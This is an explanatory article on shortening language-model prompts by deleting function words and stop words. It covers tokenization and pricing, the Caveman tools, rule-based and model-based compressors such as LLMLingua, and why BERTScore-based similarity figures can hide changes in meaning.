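# Deleting function words from prompts: what it saves and what language models still understand

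## Tokens, prices and function words

Function-word deletion shortens the text sent to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A person or a small program removes articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other words that carry grammar more than content, and leaves the nouns, main verbs, names and numbers in their original order. "Please list the reasons for the delay in the shipment" becomes "list reasons delay shipment". The companies that run these models charge by the amount of text, so the shorter version costs less to send, and a model will often answer it just as well.

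People were leaving out function words to save money long before language models. Telegraph companies charged by the word, so their customers dropped the small ones, which is why such writing is called telegraphic text. In Michael Crichton's novel *Congo* (1980), cited in the blog post *Caveman*, a field team has to economise on satellite bandwidth and gets messages like "REVUWD ORGNL TAPE HUSTN NU FINDNG", which omit most of the grammar and many of the vowels. With language models, removing the grammar also saves money, but removing the vowels usually doesn't, because of the units in which a model processes text.

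### Tokens and what they cost

Before text reaches a language model, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a short word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method for building that vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a very large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. OpenAI's tokenizer o200k_base has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Common strings become single tokens, while rarer strings stay in pieces. Teaching slides from UT Austin give the example of "strawberry", which o200k_base splits into three tokens, "st", "raw" and "berry", when the word is on its own. "Reviewed" is common enough to be a single token, but "revuwd" is so rare that it breaks into several, so Crichton's missing vowels would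 save no tokens here.

English function words are so frequent that nearly all the everyday ones ("the", "of", "and", "is", "with", "not") are single tokens that include the preceding space. An "a" therefore costs as much as "breakfast". Deleting a function word usually saves one token, so the number of function words in a text limits the saving. Ordinary prose has many of them. A parts list or a page of code has few, and its long names and serial numbers split into many tokens each, so deleting function words removes a much smaller share of its tokens.

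Providers price input and output tokens separately. Input tokens are everything sent to the model, including the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's text. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they cost more. A cost analysis posted as a GitHub Gist gives an output price of five times the input price for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and six times for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both since superseded. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and providers charge for that reasoning at the output rate. Deleting words from a prompt directly reduces only the cheaper input tokens.

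Input tokens still add up, because a model keeps no memory between requests and a chat program has to resend the whole conversation at every turn. Over twenty turns, a 1,000-token instruction adds up to 20,000 input tokens, though providers charge less for the repeated part if they have cached it. Customers on flat monthly subscriptions could ignore this, but that is changing. According to 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, some providers, including GitHub, now charge per token, and Uber has capped its employees' use of AI coding tools after urging them to use AI as much as possible. The consulting firm Accenture has been looking for ways to stop staff from spending the token budget on jobs like turning PDFs into slides.

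### Function words, content words and stop words

The instruction "The nurse must give the patient two tablets before breakfast and not with milk" has fourteen words. Seven are function words (*the*, *must*, *the*, *before*, *and*, *not*, *with*), which mainly mark grammar or logical relations. The other seven are content words (*nurse*, *give*, *patient*, *two*, *tablets*, *breakfast*, *milk*), which name things, actions, qualities or amounts. Function words belong to small, nearly closed classes (articles, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, pronouns) that gain a new member perhaps once in a century, while content words belong to open classes that grow all the time.

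Deleting the function words leaves "nurse give patient two tablets breakfast milk" and removes seven tokens, a little under half of the sentence. A reader can still tell that a nurse is to give a patient two tablets. But the obvious reading is now "two tablets with breakfast and milk", which is wrong about the breakfast and reverses the instruction about the milk. Most function words, such as the two instances of "the", are easy to restore, so losing them does no harm. A few are essential to the instruction, though they cost the same to send as the rest.

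Programmers who want to delete function words automatically often use a stop-word list, a tool that comes from text search. Hans Peter Luhn, an IBM engineer who worked on automatic indexing in the late 1950s, usually gets the credit for the idea. A search index lists the documents that contain each word. The entry for "the" would list almost every document, so it would take up space without helping to tell documents apart, and the indexer skips it. A search program that only matches words loses little by this unless the query consists entirely of skipped words, as with "to be or not to be", in which case it finds nothing.

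Stop-word lists overlap only partly with function words, because words were chosen for being common and doing little to tell documents apart, not for their grammar. A typical list includes "very", "again" and "same", which a grammarian would class as adverbs and adjectives, and omits rarer function words such as "whereas" or "notwithstanding". A patent archive might sensibly add "invention". A deeper mismatch is that classical search treats a document as a bag of words and ignores their order, so it had no use for "before" or "not". A language model reads the words in sequence and would use those two to learn when to give the tablets and what to keep away from them.

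### Two tools called caveman

In late 2025 and 2026 the practice got a nickname based on how cavemen talk in films, and people now use it for two different things.

The older tool, William Peltomäki's Caveman Compression, shortens what the model reads. It was about six months old in May 2026, going by the software directory entry SourcePulse's *caveman-compression*. Peltomäki reasons that language models are good at predicting missing grammar, so a program can safely remove whatever a model could put back. According to PyPI's *Caveman Compression*, the tool's page on the public index of Python software, the removable words include "a", "the", "is" and "are", intensifiers like "very", and connectives like "therefore", "however" and "because". Numbers, names, dates, technical terms and constraints stay. The user can choose among three methods. A rule-based program works offline in under a tenth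 of a second and removes 15 to 30% of the tokens. A second program uses a small language model, RoBERTa, to find and delete the most predictable words, which removes 20 to 30%. The third asks a large model to rewrite the text in caveman style and removes 40 to 58%, but it requires another call to a model.

In Peltomäki's three worked examples, the savings depend heavily on the text. A system prompt shrinks from 171 tokens to 72, a page of technical documentation from 137 to 79, and a résumé, which is already mostly names and figures, from 201 to 156.

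The page calls the method lossless, but its first example suggests otherwise. The original says "we should consider implementing an index" on certain database columns, and the short version reads "Add index to those columns", which turns a suggestion into an order. The sample system prompt tells the assistant to put clarity and correctness "over speed", and the compressed version drops the comparison. Peltomäki checked whether facts survive compression, and all 13 did, but at reductions of 12 to 25%, well below the 58% for the system prompt. Thirteen facts is also a small sample, and a check on facts would not catch the loss of "should consider".

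The other, more famous tool, Caveman, shortens what the model writes. Julius Brussee, a 19-year-old developer in the Netherlands, made it as a joke, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates its repository to 4 April 2026. It is a "skill", a file of instructions that tells a coding agent to answer tersely while leaving code, commands and error messages exactly as they are. Two days after it appeared, Hackaday's *So Expensive a Caveman Can Do It* (2026) showed how it changed one answer. A polite paragraph about login software that was probably not checking expiry dates properly became "Bug in auth middleware. Token expiry check use < not <=. Fix:" (a token here is a login credential). The short answer is easy to follow, and it is better than the long one because it names the faulty comparison, which the long one never does, so the two are not quite the same message at different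 lengths.

The joke became popular with people who had budget problems. By November 2026 the project had more than 100,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. Its users include developers at OpenAI, Nvidia and GitHub, according to Brussee in 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen*, and a senior OpenAI employee contributed the code that makes it work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

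Brussee advertises 65% fewer output tokens with the Caveman skill. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, measured a saving of 8.5% in *Speaking to AI Agents like Cavemen Saves 65% of Tokens. We Test* (2026), after running Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 86 automatically graded tasks with and without the skill. The skill was forced on for every reply, so this is close to a best case. An agent's output is mostly code, file edits and calls to other programs, which the skill rightly leaves alone, so there is little chat to shorten. Even in chat, asking for concise answers achieves most of the saving. On ten programming questions in the Caveman README, the project's front page, the model wrote 6,983 tokens with no instruction, 4,334 when told "Answer concisely." and 4,119 with the skill, whose rules add about 1,160 tokens of input.

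The tool deletes nothing from the user's prompt, and Brussee is firm that it never will. The README explains this by citing a June 2026 paper from Adobe Research, *CAVEWOMAN*, which found that caveman-style prompts made answers worse, while caveman-style output cut costs by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 across eight models. In its own output, the skill can drop articles but has to keep "not", "never", "no" and "only".

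Version 2 of the project, which NewReleases' *Caveman 2.0.0* describes, added an engine that shrinks the logs, tables and program output an agent reads. In one run it cut a file of 40 records from 16,098 tokens to 1,091. A reduction that large comes from the bulk and repetition of machine-made data rather than from deleting articles, so it is little evidence of what happens to a sentence without its grammar. The caveman-compress command in the same package is more relevant. It rewrites the files of standing notes that a coding agent loads at the start of a session, and it cut five such files from 6,198 tokens to 4,138, a reduction of one third. Those notes are in practice a prompt, so the finding that made Brussee leave users' messages alone would seem to apply to them as well.

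### What there is to measure

Shortening a prompt pays only if three things hold, and a tool's headline percentage speaks to the first of them alone.

The retention rate, *r*, is the usual measure of how many tokens a deletion removes. It is the share of the original tokens that remains, so the token reduction is 1 − *r*. Peltomäki's résumé kept 156 of its 201 tokens, so *r* is about 0.78 and the reduction is 22%. The count has to use the tokenizer of the model that will read the text, since word or character counts can be far off.

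A shortened prompt is useful only if the model still answers correctly. Saving tokens is worth nothing if the answer leads a nurse to give tablets with milk when they should be given without it, and sending a short prompt twice can cost more than sending the long one once. The only way to find out whether the model still answers correctly is to give it the same questions in full and shortened form and compare the scores.

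Deleting function words from a prompt does not necessarily lower the bill, which also depends on the length of the answer. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt gets a 500-token answer, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The exchange then costs as much as 1,000 + 5 × 500 = 3,500 input tokens. Deleting 30% of the prompt saves 300 of these, under 9% of the total, and an answer just 60 tokens longer would cancel the saving. If the prompt instead contains a 50,000-token document and the answer is still 500 tokens, the same 30% cut lowers the bill by nearly 29%, and no plausible increase in the answer's length would cancel that.

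## Deleting words by list or by part of speech

A program can delete function words without understanding the text. It either deletes every word on a fixed list, or labels each word with its part of speech and keeps only the chosen parts of speech. It runs in milliseconds on a laptop and always gives the same output for the same input, which helps a developer trace a wrong answer back to a missing word.

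### The steps

The program first splits the text into words and punctuation marks, and how it does this can change the meaning. The best-known stop-word list, which comes with the free Python library NLTK (Natural Language Toolkit), includes "don't". A program that splits text at the spaces will delete "don't" and lose the negation. NLTK's own splitter cuts the word into "do" and "n't", and because "n't" is not on the list, the negation remains.

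With the list method, the program compares each word with the list and drops the matches. Packt's *filtering stopwords in a tokenized sentence*, a page from a programming manual, does this in a few lines of code, reducing "Can't is a contraction" to "Can't contraction". The code doesn't put words in lower case before looking them up, which matters for prompts because every entry on the NLTK list is in lower case. Without that step, the program deletes "if" in the middle of a sentence but keeps "If" at the start.

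In the part-of-speech method, a program called a tagger labels every word before any are deleted. Tagging comes first because the tagger relies on neighbouring words to tell, for example, that "contact" is a noun in "the billing contact" and a verb in "contact the customer". *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) uses spaCy, another free library, which gives each word one of the few dozen Penn Treebank tags, a standard set of labels. A filter then keeps only the words whose labels are in an approved set, in their original order.

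Part-of-speech labels are rather coarse grammatical categories. The Penn Treebank scheme gives prepositions and conjunctions like "if" the same label, so a filter that drops "of" by label also drops "if". It labels "not" as an adverb, the same as "quickly". A well-designed program therefore checks each word against a short list of exceptions, usually negations, question words and names, before deleting it. It then joins the remaining words with single spaces and tidies the punctuation.

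### The NLTK list

Several stop-word lists are in common use. The textbook chapter *Stop words* compares three, the oldest from a search system that Cornell University developed in the 1960s. Another, Snowball, dates from 2001 and is nearly the same as the NLTK list. In a teaching notebook for JSTOR Labs, Kelber and Lawless recommend the NLTK list as a starting point and expect each researcher to modify it, but people who shorten prompts often use it unchanged.

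The list has fewer than 200 entries, many of them articles, pronouns, and forms of "be", "have" and "do". It also includes question words, and "what", "which" and "who" are among the twenty entries that *Hands-On Natural Language Processing with Python* prints as a sample. Other entries set conditions, order and limits, such as "if", "because", "until", "while", "before", "after", "above", "below", "between", "over", "under", "all", "any", "more", "most", "only", "than", "no", "nor" and "not". A search engine can ignore these words, but in an instruction they often determine what the reader has to do.

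The list is also inconsistent about such words. It has "should", "can" and "will" but not "must" or "may", and "until" but not "unless". A comment in the Snowball file says that prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs overlap so much that "classification is pointless". That is reasonable for search, but it doesn't help someone who wants to delete only the harmless words.

Programmers had this problem before people began shortening prompts. By 2013, Parkar had asked on Stack Overflow how to keep "and", "or" and "not" when deleting the words on NLTK's list from text that users typed, because a later step needed those three words as search operators.

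### One instruction, shortened three ways

Suppose a company gives a model this 23-word instruction: "If the customer has not paid by the end of the month, send a reminder to the billing contact and suspend the account."

| Method | Words left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the articles | 17 | If customer has not paid by end of month, send reminder to billing contact and suspend account. |
| Delete words on the NLTK list, but keep negations | 11 | customer not paid end month, send reminder billing contact suspend account. |
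| Keep only nouns, verbs and numbers | 11 | customer has paid end month, send reminder billing contact suspend account. |

Deleting the articles removes about a quarter of the words and leaves the instruction intact. Deleting the words on the NLTK list removes more than half, including "if". Without it, most readers would guess that the first part is a condition, but it could also mean that this customer has not paid and the model should suspend the account now.

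The last version is an instruction to suspend customers who have paid. It differs from the one above it by one word, "has" instead of "not". The filter keeps the auxiliary "has", which adds almost nothing, because the tagger labels it a verb, and drops "not" because it is an adverb.

Keeping "if" as well as "not" would restore the condition and add only one token, bringing the NLTK version to 12 words. But it is hard to know in advance which words to keep, because whether a word like "by" or "only" is essential depends on the sentence.

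A tool can also delete words it is supposed to protect. The Python package less-tokens protects negations and question words at every setting, according to its documentation page, PyPI's *less-tokens*. But the first example on that page shortens a request to explain "how I can run a Python script from the command line" to "explain run Python script command line", dropping "how". A later example also drops it, shortening "tell me how the person is feeling about the product" to "tell person feeling product".

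The same package has a more reliable safeguard, which lets a developer set how each part of a prompt is treated. The developer can mark the output format as "protected", so that it stays exactly as written, and the rules as "careful", so that the program only shortens padding and makes contractions there. Only the parts marked "free" lose their stop words. Under "careful", the billing instruction would keep every function word, though "has not" might be contracted, so the program would save almost nothing.

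### Eleven techniques on 1,242 prompts

The developer of less-tokens, Shamin Chokshi, an AI engineer at the childcare company Bright Horizons, tested its rules on a large scale in September 2026. Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, describes eleven techniques. Five use hand-written rules:

- deleting polite phrases such as "I was wondering if you could"
- deleting single filler words such as "basically"
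- replacing phrases with abbreviations, so that "for example" becomes "e.g."
- replacing "do not" with "don't" and the like
- tidying spaces and repeated punctuation

The other six techniques use NLTK. Stop-word deletion removes the words on NLTK's list, except negations and question words. A narrower rule deletes only articles and auxiliary verbs, including modals like "should". The part-of-speech filter, which Chokshi calls "caveman" mode, keeps nouns, verbs, adjectives, numerals, negations and question words. Lemmatization replaces a word with its dictionary form ("running" becomes "run"), and another technique replaces words with synonyms that take fewer tokens. The eleventh technique protects names from deletion, so "The Hague" keeps its article.

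Of the 1,242 prompts, 664 came from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks. Another 278 were real users' messages to chatbots, and 100 each came from three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene). All were in English and between 60 and 2,000 characters long, so the study leaves out the long documents for which input savings matter most.

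Chokshi ran every prompt through fifteen settings and sent the original and shortened versions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The temperature was 0, so the model always picked the most likely next token. In the table, the two similarity scores compare the answer to the shortened prompt with the answer to the original, and 1 means a perfect match.

| What the program changed | Tokens removed | Cosine similarity | BERTScore |
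|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no words deleted | 0.9% | 0.972 | 0.978 |
| Filler phrases | 1.0% | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| Filler words | 2.2% | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| Contractions | 0.9% | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| Lemmatization | 0.5% | 0.921 | 0.941 |
| Shorter synonyms | 0.2% | 0.808 | 0.909 |
| Articles and auxiliary verbs | 12.2% | 0.907 | 0.937 |
| Stop words | 29.6% | 0.857 | 0.913 |
| Part-of-speech filter | 35.2% | 0.847 | 0.910 |
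| All techniques together | 40.3% | 0.728 | 0.876 |

The control saves 0.9% because every setting also tidies spaces and punctuation, so that much of each saving doesn't come from deleting words. Nearly all the rest comes from deleting function words. Deleting only articles and auxiliaries saves 12.2%. The NLTK list saves more than twice as much because it also deletes prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions, including "if". Polite phrases, which people often blame for long prompts, account for less than a tenth of a percentage point, though they would presumably account for more in a collection made only of chat messages.

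Chokshi counted tokens with cl100k_base, an older OpenAI tokenizer, while GPT-4o-mini uses o200k_base. The difference should matter little for common function words, which are single tokens in both, but it could matter more for techniques that change the spelling of words.

### Shorter words are not cheaper

Lemmatization and synonym replacement made the prompts slightly longer than in the control, although both are meant to shorten them. The synonym rule only replaces a word when the new one appears to take fewer tokens.

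Common words are single tokens whatever their length, so shortening "running" to "run" saves nothing. The common rule of thumb that a token is about four characters or three quarters of a word, which *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) examines, wrongly suggests that cutting letters cuts tokens. Contractions also save nothing under cl100k_base, which splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", as many tokens as "do not". Chokshi expected each contraction to save about one token, but the contraction setting removed 0.89% of the tokens and the control removed 0.90%.

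Changing a word can also make it use more tokens. Crichton's "revuwd" splits into several tokens, and according to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), adding, dropping or swapping a single letter is usually enough to split a one-token word. Changing capital letters can have a similar effect. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) notes that "Hollywood" is one token and "hollywood" is three for a model from the French company Mistral. A program that converts words to lower case to look them up may therefore add tokens if it also outputs them that way.

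Rare long words split into many tokens, so a shorter synonym can save tokens, but how many depends on the provider. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens with Claude and five with Gemini or Grok.

A more careful approach checks the token count before each change. *Towards Optimizing the Costs of LLM Usage* (2024) describes eight rules, which include deleting selected stop words, changing the case of a first letter, putting a space inside a compound word and removing the dots from an acronym. The program reduces a word to its stem only where this lowers the count. Together, the rules cut the token counts of six datasets by 18 to 22%. GPTrim, a less selective tool that strips stop words, punctuation and word endings, removed more tokens but reduced quality much more.

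Misspelled words may also be harder for the model to read. *From Tokens to Words* tested whether Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, puts split words back together internally. For ordinary words cut into pieces ("ca" and "ts" for "cats"), the model's internal representation of the last piece matched the whole word more than 80% of the time at the best layer. For words with a typing error, it matched the correct word only about 40% of the time. A mismatch does not prove that the model misunderstood the sentence, and larger models probably do better, but dropping letters is not worthwhile when it also adds tokens.

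Pawar and colleagues found related evidence in four open models on seven tasks. They scored each input by how badly the tokenizer had broken up its words. In 17 of 28 combinations of model and task, the questions the model got wrong had significantly worse scores. Question difficulty may explain some of this correlation, since unusual words also tend to occur in difficult questions, and the researchers describe tokenization as a weak cause of errors.

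### What the similarity scores measure

Chokshi's savings are easy to interpret, but the quality figures are harder because they measure how much the answer changed rather than whether it was right.

For cosine similarity, a small model converts each answer into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It compares whole answers, and rewording alone does not lower it much.

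Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to compare machine translations and image captions with versions written by people. A language model gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For every token in one text, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the other by cosine similarity, then averages these best matches. Averaging over the new text's tokens gives precision (P), averaging over the reference's tokens gives recall (R), and the usual summary is F1, or 2PR/(P + R). On the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than older measures that count shared words.

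BERTScore is a good way to rank systems, but its raw scores are easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the scores fall in a narrow range and proposed a correction. They score a million random pairs of unrelated sentences, call the average *b*, and convert each raw score *s* to (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), so that an unrelated pair gets about 0. In the example on the official software's PyPI page, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies that *b* is about 0.83 for RoBERTa-large, the default model for English.

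In the Hugging Face forum post *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a user compared "who are you" with "look at the dogs" and got a BERTScore F1 of 0.875, nearly the same as the 0.876 that Chokshi reports with all eleven techniques on. The less-tokens documentation describes texts that score between 0.85 and 0.90 as having similar core content, a range that would include these two unrelated sentences.

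Chokshi does not name the model behind the scores. If it was the default, the correction lowers the control's score from 0.978 to about 0.87, the score for deleting articles and auxiliaries from 0.937 to 0.63, the score for deleting stop words from 0.913 to 0.49, and the score for deleting everything together from 0.876 to 0.27. These conversions are rough, but deleting stop words clearly changed the answers much more than a drop from 0.978 to 0.913 suggests.

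A changed answer may still be good. The control, in which the program changed only spacing and punctuation, scored 0.978 rather than 1, so the model rewords its answers even after such small changes to the prompt. Synonym replacement saved almost nothing and scored 0.909, slightly below stop-word deletion at 0.913. Chokshi blames poor synonyms, which is plausible because cosine similarity was also lower with synonyms than with stop-word deletion. But we can't tell from either score how many of the changed answers were wrong and how many were only reworded.

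A high score also doesn't mean that the answer is still right. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that when "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" is changed to a 20% increase, BERTScore gives the pair 0.97. It also rates an increase of 4% as closer to 40% than to 3.56%, because it matches "4" with "40" as similar-looking tokens and the rest of the sentence is identical. In a translation example from Zhang and colleagues, "knowledge of the German language" became "knowledge of English". Human judges ranked that translation 558th of 560 for similarity to the reference, while BERTScore ranked it 131st.

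Negation causes the same problem. According to *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), Leung and colleagues tested 20 sentence pairs, and both BERTScore and a whole-sentence method of the kind Chokshi used for cosine similarity gave high scores to a sentence and its negation. Whole-sentence similarity sometimes does better than BERTScore. In an example from *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021), a translation has "anger" where the reference has "happiness". BERTScore gives it 0.85, and cosine similarity gives it 0.61.

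BERTScore with the default model also ignores everything after the first 510 tokens, so for a long answer it compares only the openings.

Chokshi ranks the settings by token reduction multiplied by BERTScore, which has a related weakness. BERTScore varies only from 0.876 to 0.978, while the reduction varies from 0.2% to 40%, so the ranking exactly matches the order of tokens removed. Chokshi recommends stop-word deletion for its simplicity, and the part-of-speech filter because it saves the most tokens of any setting with a BERTScore above 0.90. That threshold is less informative because unrelated sentences score almost as high.

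### Results by task

Chokshi also reports results by type of task for a mixed setting called "medium", which deletes stop words, removes filler, and uses abbreviations and contractions. This setting saves 29.3% overall, slightly less than stop-word deletion alone.

| Task | Tokens removed | Cosine similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 32.5% | 0.916 | 0.929 |
| Code | 26.3% | 0.884 | 0.928 |
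| General questions | 34.5% | 0.903 | 0.922 |
| Summarization | 27.7% | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| Classification | 17.2% | 0.909 | 0.918 |
| Information extraction | 25.6% | 0.846 | 0.916 |
| Mathematics | 30.2% | 0.909 | 0.915 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 28.0% | 0.863 | 0.914 |
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 28.9% | 0.863 | 0.907 |
| Creative writing | 36.0% | 0.834 | 0.904 |
| Commonsense completion (HellaSwag) | 34.8% | 0.674 | 0.880 |

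Commonsense completion scores far below the rest on cosine similarity. Chokshi attributes this to HellaSwag items relying on small words to set up the exact situation, so that without them the model often picks a different continuation. This may well be right, but the low score could also partly reflect the format, since a different choice produces a very different answer if the model names or repeats its choice. A low score can also be harmless. In creative writing, for example, a second story about the same dragon can be as good as the first.

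The mathematics score is the most likely to mislead. Chokshi writes that the model reaches the same answer "in the large majority of cases", but a solution that goes through the same steps and ends with 40 instead of 4 would score almost as well as a correct one. GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag all have answer keys, so counting correct answers before and after deletion would have measured the effect on accuracy for 300 of the prompts, but the paper doesn't report this count. Chokshi does warn in the less-tokens documentation that the comparison function measures similarity, not correctness.

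### A government test on ten prompts

The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) ran a smaller comparison in January and February 2025. Its staff use commercial language models through Amazon's cloud service and pay by the token, and the department hoped to cut input by 20 to 60% without losing quality. Defra's *Token optimisation* compares stop-word deletion with LLMLingua-2, a model trained to choose which tokens to delete, on ten prompts sent to GPT-4.

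Stop-word deletion scored higher than LLMLingua-2 on both measures of quality, though LLMLingua-2 removed slightly more text. The scores were 0.54 against 0.47 on METEOR, which counts matching words and allows for word stems and synonyms, and 0.88 against 0.87 on BERTScore. The BERTScore difference is negligible, especially since unrelated sentences score nearly as high. The METEOR difference is larger, but with ten prompts a few odd answers could produce it. Defra acknowledges most of these limitations, noting that the scores measured textual similarity, not factual accuracy or whether the model completed the task, and that nobody weighed the savings against the loss of quality.

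In Defra's tests, both methods did better when the team left the system instructions and the user's question intact and shortened only the material in between, an arrangement it called the "Oreo" structure. GPT-4 wrote longer answers to the shortened prompts, which offset some of the tokens saved, so Defra advises counting input and output tokens together.

Defra's prompts and Chokshi's were in English. A rule-based program needs a separate word list for each language, and NLTK supplies lists for many languages. Rules may have an advantage over trained models in languages other than English. *Lost in Compression*, an August 2026 study of ten languages, found that compressors trained on English text did more damage in other languages and that deterministic methods narrowed the gap. Speakers of those languages also have more reason to shorten their prompts, because the same content usually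 takes 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens as in English.

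## Deleting words that a small model finds predictable

A stop-word filter deletes words such as "to" wherever they occur. Since 2023 researchers have built tools that decide case by case, running a smaller language model over the prompt and deleting the words it could have predicted. The reasoning is that the large model should be able to do without a word that is easy to guess. This idea goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, whose 1951 experiments showed that readers can guess much of an English text from what comes before.

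### Scoring a word by its probability

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The self-information of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability:

I(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding text)

Suppose the small model gives an article a probability of 0.9 and a person's name a probability of 0.001. The article scores −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits and the name scores −log₂ 0.001 ≈ 9.97 bits, so a tool that can keep only one of them keeps the name.

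Scores add up, so the two words together carry about 10.1 bits, or about 5.06 bits per token on average. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, about 33 here, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 33 equally likely tokens. For a single token the perplexity is 1/P, or 1.1 for the article and 1,000 for the name, so ranking single tokens by perplexity or by self-information gives the same order.

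The same word can score differently in two places. After "the customer has failed", the word "to" is nearly certain and scores close to zero. After "we drove", the next word could also be "from", "past" or "home", so "to" scores higher. A scoring tool may therefore drop the first "to" and keep the second, while a list of words to delete would treat both the same way.

### From phrases to budgets

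*Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this score in a tool called Selective Context, which shortens documents and conversation histories. A small model, LLaMA-7B or a small version of GPT-3, scores every token, one sentence at a time, because words late in a long text tend to score lower. The tool then uses the spaCy library to group the tokens of each noun phrase and adds up their scores. It deletes the lowest-scoring phrases, up to a percentage the user chooses. In one example, deleting half of the phrases left 57% of the tokens, since the deleted phrases tended to be short.

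The researchers tested Selective Context on 1,172 news articles, scientific papers and chat logs, and compared each answer with the model's answer to the full text. Deleting half of the content lowered BERTScore from 0.909 to 0.887. BERTScore drops little even for unrelated sentences, so random deletion is a better comparison. In a separate run at temperature 0, Selective Context scored 0.900 with half of the content deleted. Random deletion scored 0.873 at half and 0.899 at a fifth. On this measure, choosing words by self-information let the tool delete two and a half times as much as random deletion did for about the same drop in score.

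Later in 2023, Jiang, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft extended this idea in *LLMLingua*. They pointed out that Selective Context scores each word as if the full text before it were still there, although the large model will see only the shortened text. Their tool, also called LLMLingua, was designed for prompts made up of an instruction, several worked examples and a question. The user sets the overall share of the prompt to keep, and the tool works in three steps.

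1. It sets a budget for each part. By default the instruction keeps 85% of its tokens and the question 90%, and the examples get what remains. In a 1,000-token prompt with a 100-token instruction, a 100-token question and an overall rate of 0.3, the examples would get 300 − 85 − 90 = 125 of their 800 tokens.
2. It ranks the examples by perplexity and keeps the least predictable ones whole, up to twice their budget. If they use less than that, the instruction and the question get the difference.
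3. It cuts the remaining text into segments of 100 tokens and deletes the tokens whose perplexity falls below a threshold. When it scores a segment, the text before it is the already shortened version.

The output can be almost unreadable, but GPT-3.5 coped with it. These are the results on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where the full prompt has eight worked examples:

| Prompt | Tokens | Correct answers |
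|---|---|---|
| Eight examples in full | 2,366 | 78.9% |
| Eight examples without NLTK stop words | 1,882 | 76.3% |
| One example in full | 422 | 77.1% |
| LLMLingua, moderate setting | 446 | 79.1% |
| LLMLingua, strictest setting | 117 | 77.3% |
| Selective Context, moderate setting | 452 | 54.0% |
| Selective Context, strictest setting | 157 | 44.2% |
| No examples | 11 | 48.8% |

LLMLingua's best-known result is a 117-token prompt that is 20 times shorter than the original and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or about 20 of the 1,300 problems. But much of the saving comes from dropping whole examples. One complete example, with no words deleted, did nearly as well as the full prompt. Deleting words helps more at the strictest setting, which leaves no room for a complete example.

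At the moderate setting, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 72.9% when the researchers scored all the text in one pass instead of segment by segment (step 3), and to 73.6% when they left out the separate budgets.

According to a summary on Microsoft's research site, LLMLingua became part of LlamaIndex, a widely used library for supplying documents to language models.

### A classifier trained on GPT-4's deletions

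A largely overlapping team dropped perplexity in *LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), for two reasons. A model like LLaMA scores each word using only the words before it, although the words after it may show that it matters. Predictability is also only an indirect measure of whether the text still works without the word.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to shorten 5,169 transcripts of city council meetings under strict rules, such as "You can ONLY remove unimportant words." They gave it pieces of at most 512 tokens, because it cut far too much from long texts. On average, a transcript shrank from 3,635 tokens to 1,415. A program then compared each original with its shortened version and labelled every original word "preserve" or "discard". GPT-4 sometimes broke the rules by changing or adding words, so the researchers threw out the 5% of examples with the most new words and the 10% in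 which the labels matched worst.

They used these labels to train a classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters that reads text in both directions. For each word in a text, the classifier outputs the probability that the word belongs in the shortened version. Given a 1,000-word text and a retention rate *r* of 0.5, the tool keeps the 500 words with the highest probabilities, in their original order.

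GPT-3.5 answered 87.8% of questions about other council meetings correctly with the full transcripts, and 86.9% after LLMLingua-2 cut them from 3,003 tokens to 970. LLMLingua reached 67.5% and Selective Context 66.3%, though both kept more tokens. LLMLingua-2 had an advantage here because the meetings resemble its training texts. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, LLMLingua-2 scored an average of 39.1 with about 2,000 tokens, compared with 44.0 for the full 10,295. LLMLingua scored 34.6, and Selective Context scored 24.8, barely more than the 23.5 that the model reached without any document. On GSM8K, where one complete example is nearly enough, LLMLingua-2 and LLMLingua got the same score at the moderate setting.

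For readers who want to know whether all this beats a word list, *Lost in Compression* has the most useful comparison. GPT-5.4-mini, a small 2026 model, answered 300 reading questions in English after different programs had shortened the passages:

| Passage | Share of tokens kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 97.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | about 75% | 93.7% |
| Random deletion | about 75% | 88.3% |
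| Stop words deleted, other words in dictionary form | about 72% | 82.3% |
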